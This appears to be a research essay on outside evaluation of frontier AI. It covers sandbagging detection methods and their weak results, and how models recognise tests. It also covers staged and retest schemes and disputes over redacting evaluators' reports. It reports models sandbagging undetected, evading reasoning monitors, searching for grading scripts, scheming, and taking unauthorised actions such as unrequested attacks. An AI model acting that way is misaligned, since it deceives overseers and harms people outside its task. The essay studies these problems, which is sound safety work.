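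The method has since done much worse on models trained to hide a skill. Taylor and colleagues found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where their models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't, compared with about 2 for models that were only told to underperform. With a gap that small, an evaluator would struggle to choose a cut-off that caught most sandbagging without also flagging models that weren't sandbagging. The scores of 0% to 16% on the Elicitation Game's models are even more discouraging. Tice and colleagues did get high ratios on two password-locked models of their own, so the method's success depends a lot on how the researchers built the lock.

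Adding noise to the weights is still worth trying on short tests, where it takes little compute. It can suit a cautious developer, because the evaluator needs permission to alter the weights but doesn't have to see them. A large rise in the score is worth investigating, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model isn't hiding a capability.

### The auditing games

In the studies above, researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a team could identify such models without being told which they were. A red team chose the tests and prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase they could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations, and in the second they could also fine-tune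 the models.

The red team had given some of the models odd but harmless behaviors to see whether these would cause false alarms. To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each model that was sandbagging and at 50% or less for each model that wasn't, and present clear evidence.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
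|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

Without fine-tuning, the team classified only one of the five models correctly. It identified one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. The only model it was confident about deploying, Cedar, was the other sandbagging model. With fine-tuning, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than flipping a coin. The mistakes are clear enough, although some of the high estimates were probably exaggerated to meet the winning threshold.

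Cedar escaped detection because its answers looked like those of a weaker model, much like the exact imitation described in the previous section. Prompting didn't help, because the prompts that raised scores did so even for models that weren't hiding capabilities. Yew was an ordinary small model presented as a larger one, and the team found its failures suspicious partly because they expected a larger model to do better.

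A better clue came from Cedar's activations, where probes for deception gave consistently high readings across many tests. But the probes also reacted to some of the harmless habits, and the team gave them little weight because it had no good way to tell which readings to believe. A more trusted probe would have helped with Cedar, though Taylor and colleagues found that the probes would not have caught Oak.

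Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration was the most successful method. It brought out the full ability of both sandbagging models, but the researchers only established this for Oak after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to prepare a demonstration of a hacking exercise. Training Oak on other tasks had revealed nothing. The team had 240 person-hours across the two phases and full access to the weights, which put it in a better position than many outside evaluators.

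Fine-tuning also caused false alarms. It raised Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 percentage points, although Baobab was hiding nothing. It raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The clearest case of fine-tuning teaching a skill rather than revealing one was in noughts and crosses. Models learned to play almost perfectly from one game, because the opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the winning sequence.

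Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers fine-tune a model on the test task before measuring its ability. This is good advice because fine-tuning also corrects for poor elicitation, but it does not show whether the model was sandbagging.

The game also gives almost no information about detection rates. Catching one of two sandbagging models gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for the true rate. The fine-tuning method worked on both models, but its true rate could still be as low as 16%. An easier trial game went better, with one of two sandbagging models caught and no false alarms, so the difficulty of the cases affects the result.

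### Newer methods and newer models

Several groups repeated or extended these experiments in 2026. Niyigaba and colleagues told four newer open models to underperform and then tried to recover their scores on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Mistral 24B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 27 | 47 | 17 |
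| Writing the start of the reply | 31 | 68 | 42 | 28 |
| Five solved examples | 16 | 73 | 51 | 20 |
| Random noise | 33 | 56 | 46 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 65 | 57 | 60 | 74 |
| Fine-tuning selected attention heads | 71 | 70 | 64 | 77 |

Solved examples worked best for Qwen but made Mistral perform worse. Noise raised Qwen's and Llama's scores a lot but barely affected GPT-OSS's. So an evaluator who had checked a method on one model could not safely assume it would work on another, even though the hidden behaviour was of the same kind.

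Niyigaba and colleagues chose which attention heads to switch off by comparing each model's activity when it was answering honestly with its activity when it was underperforming. In all four models, groups of heads that normally worked together did so less during underperformance. Switching off the heads that changed most raised the model's score when it was underperforming and lowered it by at most 1.25 points when it was answering honestly. This suggests that the method may produce few false alarms, but the researchers had not tried it on a set of models in which someone else had hidden underperforming models among honest ones.

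Tan and colleagues edited the activations at a single layer of three smaller models, moving them towards the values they take when the model performs honestly. The edit recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs on models that had been told to underperform, or trained to do so by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The median recovery was 96% of the gap between the underperforming and honest scores. The edit failed at every layer on circuit-broken models.

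A second edit, which replayed the internal traces left by the password, did restore the circuit-broken models' ability. Both edits help explain how sandbagging works inside a model but are hard to use in an audit. Calculating the first required 40 questions that the model had answered both honestly and dishonestly, and an evaluator who suspects sandbagging usually has no answers known to be honest. The second starts from a password, although the password's exact content mattered surprisingly little.

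Evaluators who see only a model's answers can look for unusual patterns in them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a statistical method from school testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. This makes it possible to flag a model that misses easy questions but gets hard ones right. At a 10% false alarm rate, the check flagged at least 90% of runs in which models had been told to underperform selectively, but only 35% of those in which they underperformed across the board.

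A second check compared each model's estimated ability with its own past record and caught 84% of the runs with general underperformance. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of all sandbagging runs. These detection rates are among the best available for ordinary access, but they come from models that were instructed to underperform. The second check also needs a score from an earlier run in which the model didn't sandbag, which a new model doesn't have. If the second check also had a 10% false alarm rate, and the two checks erred independently, together they would wrongly flag 19% of honest models.

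Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal hidden capabilities that other methods miss. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, 16% to 36% of the time, leading models could sandbag without being detected by a monitor that read their reasoning.

The models whose weights or activations researchers altered in these experiments are all open and well behind the best models of late 2026. The experiments replicate earlier ones on newer models, but the success rates could be quite different on the models that outside evaluators are now asked to assess.

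### Can models recognise a test?

A model that holds back only in tests has to recognise when it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can do this. They showed each model records of tests and of real use, 746 in all, and asked it to identify which records came from tests.

The models scored between 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). As with the lie-detection probes, 0.5 is what guessing would score and 1 is perfect recognition. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

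Li and colleagues found that these results changed with the wording of the question and with which company's model had written the replies in the real conversations. The models also tended to call everything a test. In one comparison, they gave real conversations an average test rating of between about 0.4 and 0.6, depending on which company's model had written the replies, so a rating of 0.83 for a benchmark is less striking than it sounds.

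Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably gives something close to an upper limit on how often it would notice a test unprompted, provided it answers honestly. Counting how often it mentions a test in its reasoning gives a lower limit. The two can be far apart. O'Brien reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's tests for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Evaluators who tracked only disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

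Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which spoken awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. These system cards used different tests, so the drop from 80% to 2.3% is not evidence of a trend. Activations are a more stable source of evidence, at least for open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with a score above 0.7 at the best layer.

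It is less clear how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour. As described earlier, editing o3's reasoning to remove remarks about being tested nearly doubled its rate of covert actions. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study that found reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another that found recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and on what it stands to gain.

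A model's awareness that it is being tested casts doubt on its failures and its good behaviour, but not on its successes, which show the skill either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Declining was reasonable, and more informative than reporting a clean result with a footnote about the model's awareness.

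Evaluators can also test whether a model is willing to sandbag. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which a model answers harmless data-analysis questions after reading that a high score will lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. Because the task is harmless, evaluators can separately measure how well the model does when it has no reason to fail. If it scores lower after reading the threat, it is willing to sandbag when it believes the threat. This doesn't establish that it sandbagged on any real test of dangerous skills, where its true ability is unknown.

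### From planted cases to natural ones

Planted capabilities may be easier to recover than natural ones. A password lock is a simple rule, often added in a brief final stage of training, and a little more training can undo it. In a toy experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. The researchers had also usually trained the hidden skill thoroughly before locking it, which may have made it easier to recover than a skill the model had learned incidentally.

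A model that sandbags for its own reasons might also resist training meant to reveal its capabilities. It could perform well when it suspected it was being trained, to avoid being changed, and keep underperforming elsewhere. It could also thwart reinforcement learning by failing so consistently that there was never a good answer to reward. Password-locked models have no such strategies, so one good demonstration is enough to bring out the capabilities they hide.

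Natural cases could also be easier to find. The red team's models had already learned when to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about it. Today's models would probably have to work out whether to hold back, on which questions and by how much, and some of that might appear in their reasoning or activations. Taylor and colleagues think current models would probably not sandbag undetectably without special training, but give no firm assurance of this.

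Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, and this leaves a gap in any calculation that needs a test's sensitivity. Suppose that a share w of natural cases resembles the planted ones. Then

overall sensitivity = w × (rate on planted cases) + (1 − w) × (rate on the rest)

If a method finds 95% of planted cases, and those cases represent half of the capabilities that models actually hide (w = 0.5), its overall sensitivity could be anything from 47.5% to 97.5%, because its detection rate on the other half is unknown. Testing it on more password-locked models would make the 95% estimate more precise but would barely narrow that range. Building test cases in more varied ways would help more, especially if the people who build them don't also design the detection methods.

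Researchers can't use known natural cases to measure how often current methods miss hidden capabilities either, because those cases are only the ones somebody noticed. Mistral Large explained in writing why it gave wrong answers, in a test designed to tempt it to underperform. If it had failed the same third of the problems in an ordinary test without explaining why, it would have looked weak at maths.

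## What goes wrong between one stage and the next?

An evaluation covers only one version of a model, with one set of tools, on the day of the test, even if the evaluator finds every hidden capability. The company may have been using the model for months by then, and may change it the following week.

### Harm before the test

Companies use models internally before outsiders test them, and Apollo Research warns that staff may discover what a model can do through use rather than testing. As Apollo has argued, a test of the final checkpoint would have come too late to detect the Hugging Face break-in.

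OpenAI's own account strengthens this argument. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal-only research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and running with reduced safeguards. An evaluation scheme that starts when a company plans a release would not have covered this model. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, calls the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This is an allegation, but if the figure is even roughly right, pre-release tests miss a lot.

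Outside testing may not have been the only protection missing when the break-in happened, though. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the guardrails on its public systems would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Charnock and colleagues add that OpenAI's monitors of written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. Extending those monitors to internal tests would have been much cheaper than bringing in outside evaluators.

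Outsiders are more useful for finding gaps that a company doesn't know about. In its March pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting could mislabel an agent's traffic and make monitoring much less likely. It also found that a bug left subagents (helper models that an agent calls) unmonitored.

Apollo wants outside assessment to begin during training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes three kinds:

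| Assessment | What the evaluator examines | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Versions saved during training, with their raw reasoning | A tendency that appears partway through training and later disappears from view | Rivals could train on the reasoning if a lot of it leaked |
| Data inspections | Training examples, reward systems and records of the model's attempts | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether the cause was one faulty dataset or many small incentives | Evaluators need to know closely guarded details of the training method |
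| Process reviews | A log of what staff noticed during training and what they changed in response | Whether repeated fixes removed a problem or only its visible signs | Nobody knows how much fixing of this kind is too much |

Apollo reasons that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for evaluators to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier version may lack one of these properties. Some evidence suggests that relevant behaviour changes during training. Charnock and colleagues report that o3's written remarks about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of reinforcement learning. A test of only the final model would have missed this rise.

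Apollo admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. It also says that no schemer has yet emerged naturally, so nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with perfect access. Apollo plans to carry out these assessments itself, which gives it an interest in the answer. This is enough to justify trials, especially of checkpoint tests. A company can run an evaluator's tests on its own checkpoints while training continues, so the tests need not delay a release.

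Data inspections are harder to arrange, but they could start with an old training run, or with only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. OpenAI's pilot will test some of these ideas. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo's access will include records of how staff intervened in training.

Earlier testing also means more tests on models without safeguards, and such tests have caused harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In a fourth, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The evaluators had deliberately left the cyber safeguards off in all four. Anyone who tests partly trained models needs containment at least strict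 enough to prevent such incidents, which adds to the cost of testing early.

Regular reporting on internal models would be an easier remedy. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development. They suggest that companies report benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Companies would also report which tasks the models do and how long they work without human steering. These reports could alert rivals to a new model well before its release, so the most sensitive details would go only to regulators and trusted reviewers. The reports would help outsiders see where risk is growing, but they would be too slow to stop something like the Hugging Face break-in, which METR (2026)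 describes as a multi-day hack.

### Results that go out of date

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a complete attack on a practice network. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10. A company that relied on the first result might have prepared for half the newer checkpoint's success rate.

Ten attempts per version are too few to show that the newer version is better. If both had the same ability, a gap at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time. Evaluators would need roughly 40 attempts per version to have a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one. This uncertainty is hardly reassuring, because the first result was a poor guide even to the first version. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

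A test result can also go out of date even when the model's weights stay the same. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who pays for three has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. More reasoning time or a new tool may raise the odds further. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation. A test of the model alone becomes less predictive as a company builds more around it.

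Sometimes the later version is safer. Apollo Research recommended against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. It later found that the released version schemed half as often in tests that gave the model no particular goal, but that the rate had not changed significantly in tests that pushed a goal strongly. Apollo remains unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious.

To deal with such changes, companies and evaluators can agree on retest triggers, which are events that reopen an earlier result. Charnock and colleagues suggest:

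- a major increase in capability
- more computing time or tools for the model
- changes to monitoring or to agents' permissions
- a serious incident, or evidence that a safeguard has failed

AISI would add advances made elsewhere that let users get more out of the same model.

Triggers focus evaluators' time where it is most useful, but most of these events are visible only inside the company. Evaluators therefore depend on the company to report them, and may disagree with it about whether an increase was "major". Retesting after an incident also comes too late to prevent that incident. A fixed schedule fills some of these gaps, but it takes evaluators' time when little has changed and lets the company prepare for each visit. Using both triggers and a fixed schedule is better than using either alone.

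Evaluators could also start early by testing a similar model. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, which are available sooner than the final version. This would give evaluators more time, but the institute says that how similar the two models have to be is an open scientific question. The results from the range suggest that even checkpoints with the same name may differ too much.

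A safety margin allows for changes that nobody has tested yet. The company acts when a model reaches a level some way below the dangerous one, which leaves room for improvement before the next decision. Suppose that a model's measured ability doubles every d months, that t months pass between a test and the next decision, and that better prompts or tools could multiply the ability by e. The dangerous level should then be at least

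2^(t/d) × e

times the level at which the company acts.

For example, if ability doubles every four months, decisions are three months apart, and better tools could double what the model can do, the margin is a factor of about 3.4. If danger began with tasks that take a skilled person 34 hours, the company would have to act at about 10 hours. At the assumed rate, improvement in the models alone would take seven months to get from 10 hours to 34, so the company might accept restrictions up to seven months before they were strictly necessary. Monthly tests would cut this to five months but wouldn't eliminate it, because the allowance for better tools would stay the same.

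These figures are invented, and the formula assumes smooth progress. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. A new training method could make a model cross the whole margin between one test and the next.

### Tests that people and models learn to expect

When an evaluator reports a problem, the company learns something about the test as well as the model. Suppose an early test finds 100 faults. The company's fixes remove 70 of them and stop the other 30 from showing up on that test. Repeating the test would find nothing, but a new test that detects 80% of the remaining faults would find 24.

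This can happen without any dishonesty. Apollo Research gives the example of staff who notice alarming reasoning in what a model writes and respond by training it on nicer-looking examples. If they do this often enough, the effect is hard to distinguish from training the model to hide its reasons. Dishonesty is also possible, and METR (2024) noted that outside evaluators may worry that someone has adjusted a model specifically to fail their tasks.

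Models may also learn what tests look like. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes models that search for grading scripts during a test and reason about what the grader wants.

Keeping some tests secret would help, but the tests usually run on the company's servers, where the company could record every question. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call for "mutual privacy", which would protect both the evaluator's tests and the company's model. The AI Security Institute suggests that companies agree not to log its questions. That would protect the tests but make the model somewhat less secure, because logs also help a company notice a thief using an evaluator's account.

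Secret tests also make it harder for the company to respond to the results. It can't check whether a question was faulty, or easily fix a weakness it hasn't seen. The evaluator can share a few examples but then has to replace them, and experts take a long time to write good tests of dangerous skills. It therefore makes sense to use known tests for routine checks during development and save the secret ones for release decisions.

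Unannounced checks make it harder for a company to prepare. Inspectors of nuclear sites, food hygiene and drug factories all use them. Suppose a company leaves an important monitor off on 10% of days. If a visit on one of those days would reveal the problem, twelve visits on random days would have a 72% chance of catching it at least once, while twelve announced visits might never catch it.

Charnock and colleagues warn that surprise visits are expensive. The company needs evaluators it has already vetted, devices for them to use, and staff who can help at short notice. It might even have to pause a large training run. The visits add little where records are hard to alter.

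Even when evaluators visit a company unannounced, the model may still detect that it is being tested. Records of the model's ordinary work are more useful for this problem, because the model did that work before anyone chose to examine it. The model might still have been able to infer that someone could read its records later, but not which ones they would read.

Using several evaluators also makes it harder for a company to prepare, because a company that has learned one team's methods may not know another's. But it means more outsiders learn the company's secrets and more experts spend time on the same model. OpenAI has four outside assessors, but it gave each a different task, so many of their findings won't get a second opinion. It would be worth having two teams work separately on the most important questions and then compare results.

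### Acting on an uncertain result

A gate also needs a rule for inconclusive results. For example, on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety policy. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical, and on 3 September it began a limited release. It gave the full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

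On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute published results from testing a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. The targets were outside its task, and nobody had asked it to attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

OpenAI deserves some credit for acting on 7 August. If it had waited until the danger was clear, staff could have kept using Astra under the old controls for another 25 days. The AI Security Institute's findings appeared 25 days after the release began. OpenAI may have known of them sooner, since the institute aims to report to companies before deployment, but outsiders could not consider them before the release.

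The findings also show a tendency to attack without being asked, whereas OpenAI had judged whether the model's capabilities were "Critical". Refusing users' requests wouldn't prevent an unrequested attack, although filters that check the model's own actions might. Whether to release a capable agent should therefore depend on tests of both its capabilities and its tendencies.

OpenAI's early action and a policy of waiting for proof can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. Suppose that a company's limit is a 10% success rate on a practice attack, and that it wants 95% confidence before drawing a conclusion:

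| Successes in ten attempts | Restrict only if a rate above 10% is shown | Restrict unless a rate above 10% is excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No restriction | Restrict: the rate could be as high as 26% |
| 3 | No restriction: the rate could be as low as 9% | Restrict |
| 6 | Restrict: the rate is at least 30% | Restrict |

The stricter rule restricts even the model that failed every time. To clear that model, the company would need 29 failures in a row. A model with a true success rate of only 1% would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts, in which case it would need more tests.

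The stricter rule causes these false alarms, but it gives companies a much better incentive. A company that has to act only when danger is shown can avoid acting by testing less, while one that has to rule the danger out has a reason to test more. Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would restrict every model forever, because no series of tests can prove that a capability is absent. So the company has to say in advance how much remaining risk it will accept.

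That depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If restrictions cause a loss of C and would prevent a loss of L, they are worthwhile when the probability of danger, p, is greater than C/L. If L is 100 times C, the company should restrict the model when p exceeds 1%. In the earlier example of three clean test results, the remaining risk was 0.09% if the tests were independent and 1.1% if they shared a blind spot. The company should release the model in the first case and restrict it in the second, even though the test results are identical.

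Sandbagging also raises p. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's finding that Astra, when prompted to underperform on tests, could evade even monitors designed to catch this. Clean results on Astra in other areas therefore deserve less trust.

Minor precautions are justified at a lower probability of danger than drastic ones, so a company can respond in steps. It might tighten internal controls on weak evidence, limit access on stronger evidence, and cancel a release only when the danger is fairly clear. OpenAI roughly followed this pattern with Astra.

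False alarms can delay useful products, keep good tools from people who defend computer systems, and make companies less willing to listen next time. After its advice on Claude Opus 4, Apollo said that it would make more targeted recommendations in future. But missed dangers harm companies too. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Outsiders know little about how companies weigh these drawbacks in practice. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

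### Should evaluators stay permanently?

Evaluators who worked continuously inside a company could test new checkpoints as they appeared and notice unreported changes. Charnock and colleagues think AI is already moving fast enough to justify this. The main objections concern security, independence and staff.

Attackers see evaluators as a way to reach models. METR (2026) estimates that whoever stole its key in March used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often involve heavy use and strange errors. In May, a database that a bug had exposed to outsiders turned out to contain some sensitive model data by mistake, although METR thinks the attackers never got it.

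These incidents are a better reason to move deep testing on site than to refuse it altogether. But on-site evaluators may overhear things unrelated to their work, and network controls can't stop them from remembering an idea that fits in one sentence. Companies can reduce this risk with confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough rules, evaluators could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

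Evaluators' dependence on the host company is a more serious problem. Evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may start to share their assumptions, and they need the company's goodwill to stay. Charnock and colleagues suggest that members of the evaluators' organization who work elsewhere should regularly review the findings. Replacing the on-site team from time to time would also help, but each change would lose some of the knowledge that makes a permanent team useful. Evaluators may also be tempted by the prospect of a job at the company. American banking law addresses this temptation by barring certain senior examiners, for one year, from paid work for a bank they supervised.

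Money can also create dependence. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. The nonprofits that were discussing pilots with Anthropic would use their own funding. But a company can still cut off an evaluator it doesn't pay, so a fixed term of access that the company cannot end early would protect independence better than funding rules alone.

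The shortage of evaluators is the hardest objection to answer quickly. METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. Placing two teams of that size at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 72 people, many of whom would have to give up other testing or research. The work also takes a lot of computing power. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of model access to analyse the records of the Hugging Face break-in.

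A small permanent team at each company would be a reasonable compromise, with specialists joining it when something triggers a retest. America's nuclear regulator similarly keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant. Such a team couldn't check everything, but it would know the company's systems before something went wrong. The investigators at OpenAI had to ask how the company had put together the data they were analysing, and then request a fuller set of transcripts.

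## What can outsiders conclude when evidence is withheld?

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the November 2026 public version, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, METR wrote that the public must therefore "rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

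Withholding evidence that is open to interpretation deprives outsiders of more than withholding a simple measurement would. According to METR, much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together. Another reader might have reached a different conclusion, but outsiders can't find out. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and says its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. However, some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

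Cotra had argued in September that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. She pointed out that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to game the tests. An accountant's signature is useful largely because other accountants would apply the same rules to the same books. Evaluators of AI companies don't yet have such rules, so their readers need the evidence more.

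Sam McCandlish argued in defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He called this a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing the pros and cons.

His safety argument is strongest for withholding methods, because if a particular change to training explained much of the speed-up, a rival could copy it. The argument is weaker for withholding the size of the effect, because a rival can't do much with a more precise figure for Anthropic's progress. Yet ETV Bharat reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too. That case is harder, because readers need the analysis to judge whether the speed-up will continue, but rivals might learn from it which shortages Anthropic had overcome.

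Other reviews left out much less. METR's Lucas Sato said its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 omitted details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said that none of this affected the conclusions. In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

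That review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November study drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data. An evaluator who sees more confidential material has more to leave out of the published report, so deeper access can make the report better supported but harder for outsiders to check.

An evaluator who has read both the private and public versions of a company's own report can still tell readers whether the public version is misleading, even though readers don't learn what the withheld passages contain. METR's March review of Anthropic's sabotage report covered the redactions. For its later review of the section on automated research, METR had access to five passages that the public couldn't read.

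### The dispute over publication

In September, Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

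The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

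These replies are compatible with much of what the sources described, since a right to approve a newcomer's report is a form of editorial control. The claims about the negotiations come from unnamed people and are hard to check. But Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If the company decides what counts as confidential, this clause could give it nearly as much control over publication as a veto would.

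Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic published its terms for METR. As CNA reported, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. The study of research speed had begun earlier, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, so the November report is not a fair test of the new terms.

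### How much should evaluators publish?

Charnock and colleagues compare four options, assuming in each case that the company itself receives the full findings:

| What the public gets | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Companies have little to fear from taking part | Nobody outside can judge the review or press the company to act |
| A notice with the company's name, the purpose and the dates | Outsiders know that a review took place | They may assume that the company passed |
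| A summary of the findings, access, limits and recommendations | Readers learn the conclusions and how much the evaluator could see | They can't examine the evidence |
| A detailed report with methods and evidence | Readers can separate well-supported findings from tentative ones | It takes more work and may reveal secrets or weaknesses |

Even an unpublished review can make a company safer. Anthropic fixed one bug in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it, without needing public pressure. Publication matters more when a fix is expensive or the company disagrees with the finding. It also lets other developers check their own systems for the same weakness.

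A company and its evaluators may compromise on a summary, but they still have to agree on what belongs in it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of pressure to leave out a near-miss because it did no harm, even though it revealed an important weakness. They recommend detailed reports and want the company to publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting any others.

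But a detailed report can turn into something closer to a summary once the company has removed the evidence. The limits on redaction therefore matter as much as the format:

| Proposed by | What the company could remove | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Evaluators keep editorial control and state whether redactions affect their conclusions |
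| AI Evaluator Forum | Only what protects critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety | The redaction process has a time limit |
| Amodei, as Charnock and colleagues describe his plan | Security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive information, and third parties' confidential information | The company can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
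| METR, as CNA describes its October proposal | No list of permitted grounds reported | Timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions |

All four would stop a company from hiding a bad result. It is less clear that any would have prevented the November redactions. Anthropic described the material as confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which fits Amodei's category of commercially sensitive information. McCandlish's argument could also qualify under the Forum's exceptions for intellectual property and public safety. The Forum's word "critical" sets a stricter standard, but someone has to decide whether a passage meets it, and the company is not neutral.

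An independent referee who could read the disputed passages would help. Evaluators could also give a fuller report to a smaller audience. For the most serious unresolved concerns, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators send a largely unredacted report to a government body. This addresses the company's worry about rivals better than its worry about legal trouble, since the same officials might investigate the company.

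Evaluators also need to be able to say what is missing. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms, but METR and Redwood Research explained how significant the redactions were. METR's Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, left out some supporting context without publicly marking each gap, so readers can't tell which claims had more support than they could see.

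### What a company's silence implies

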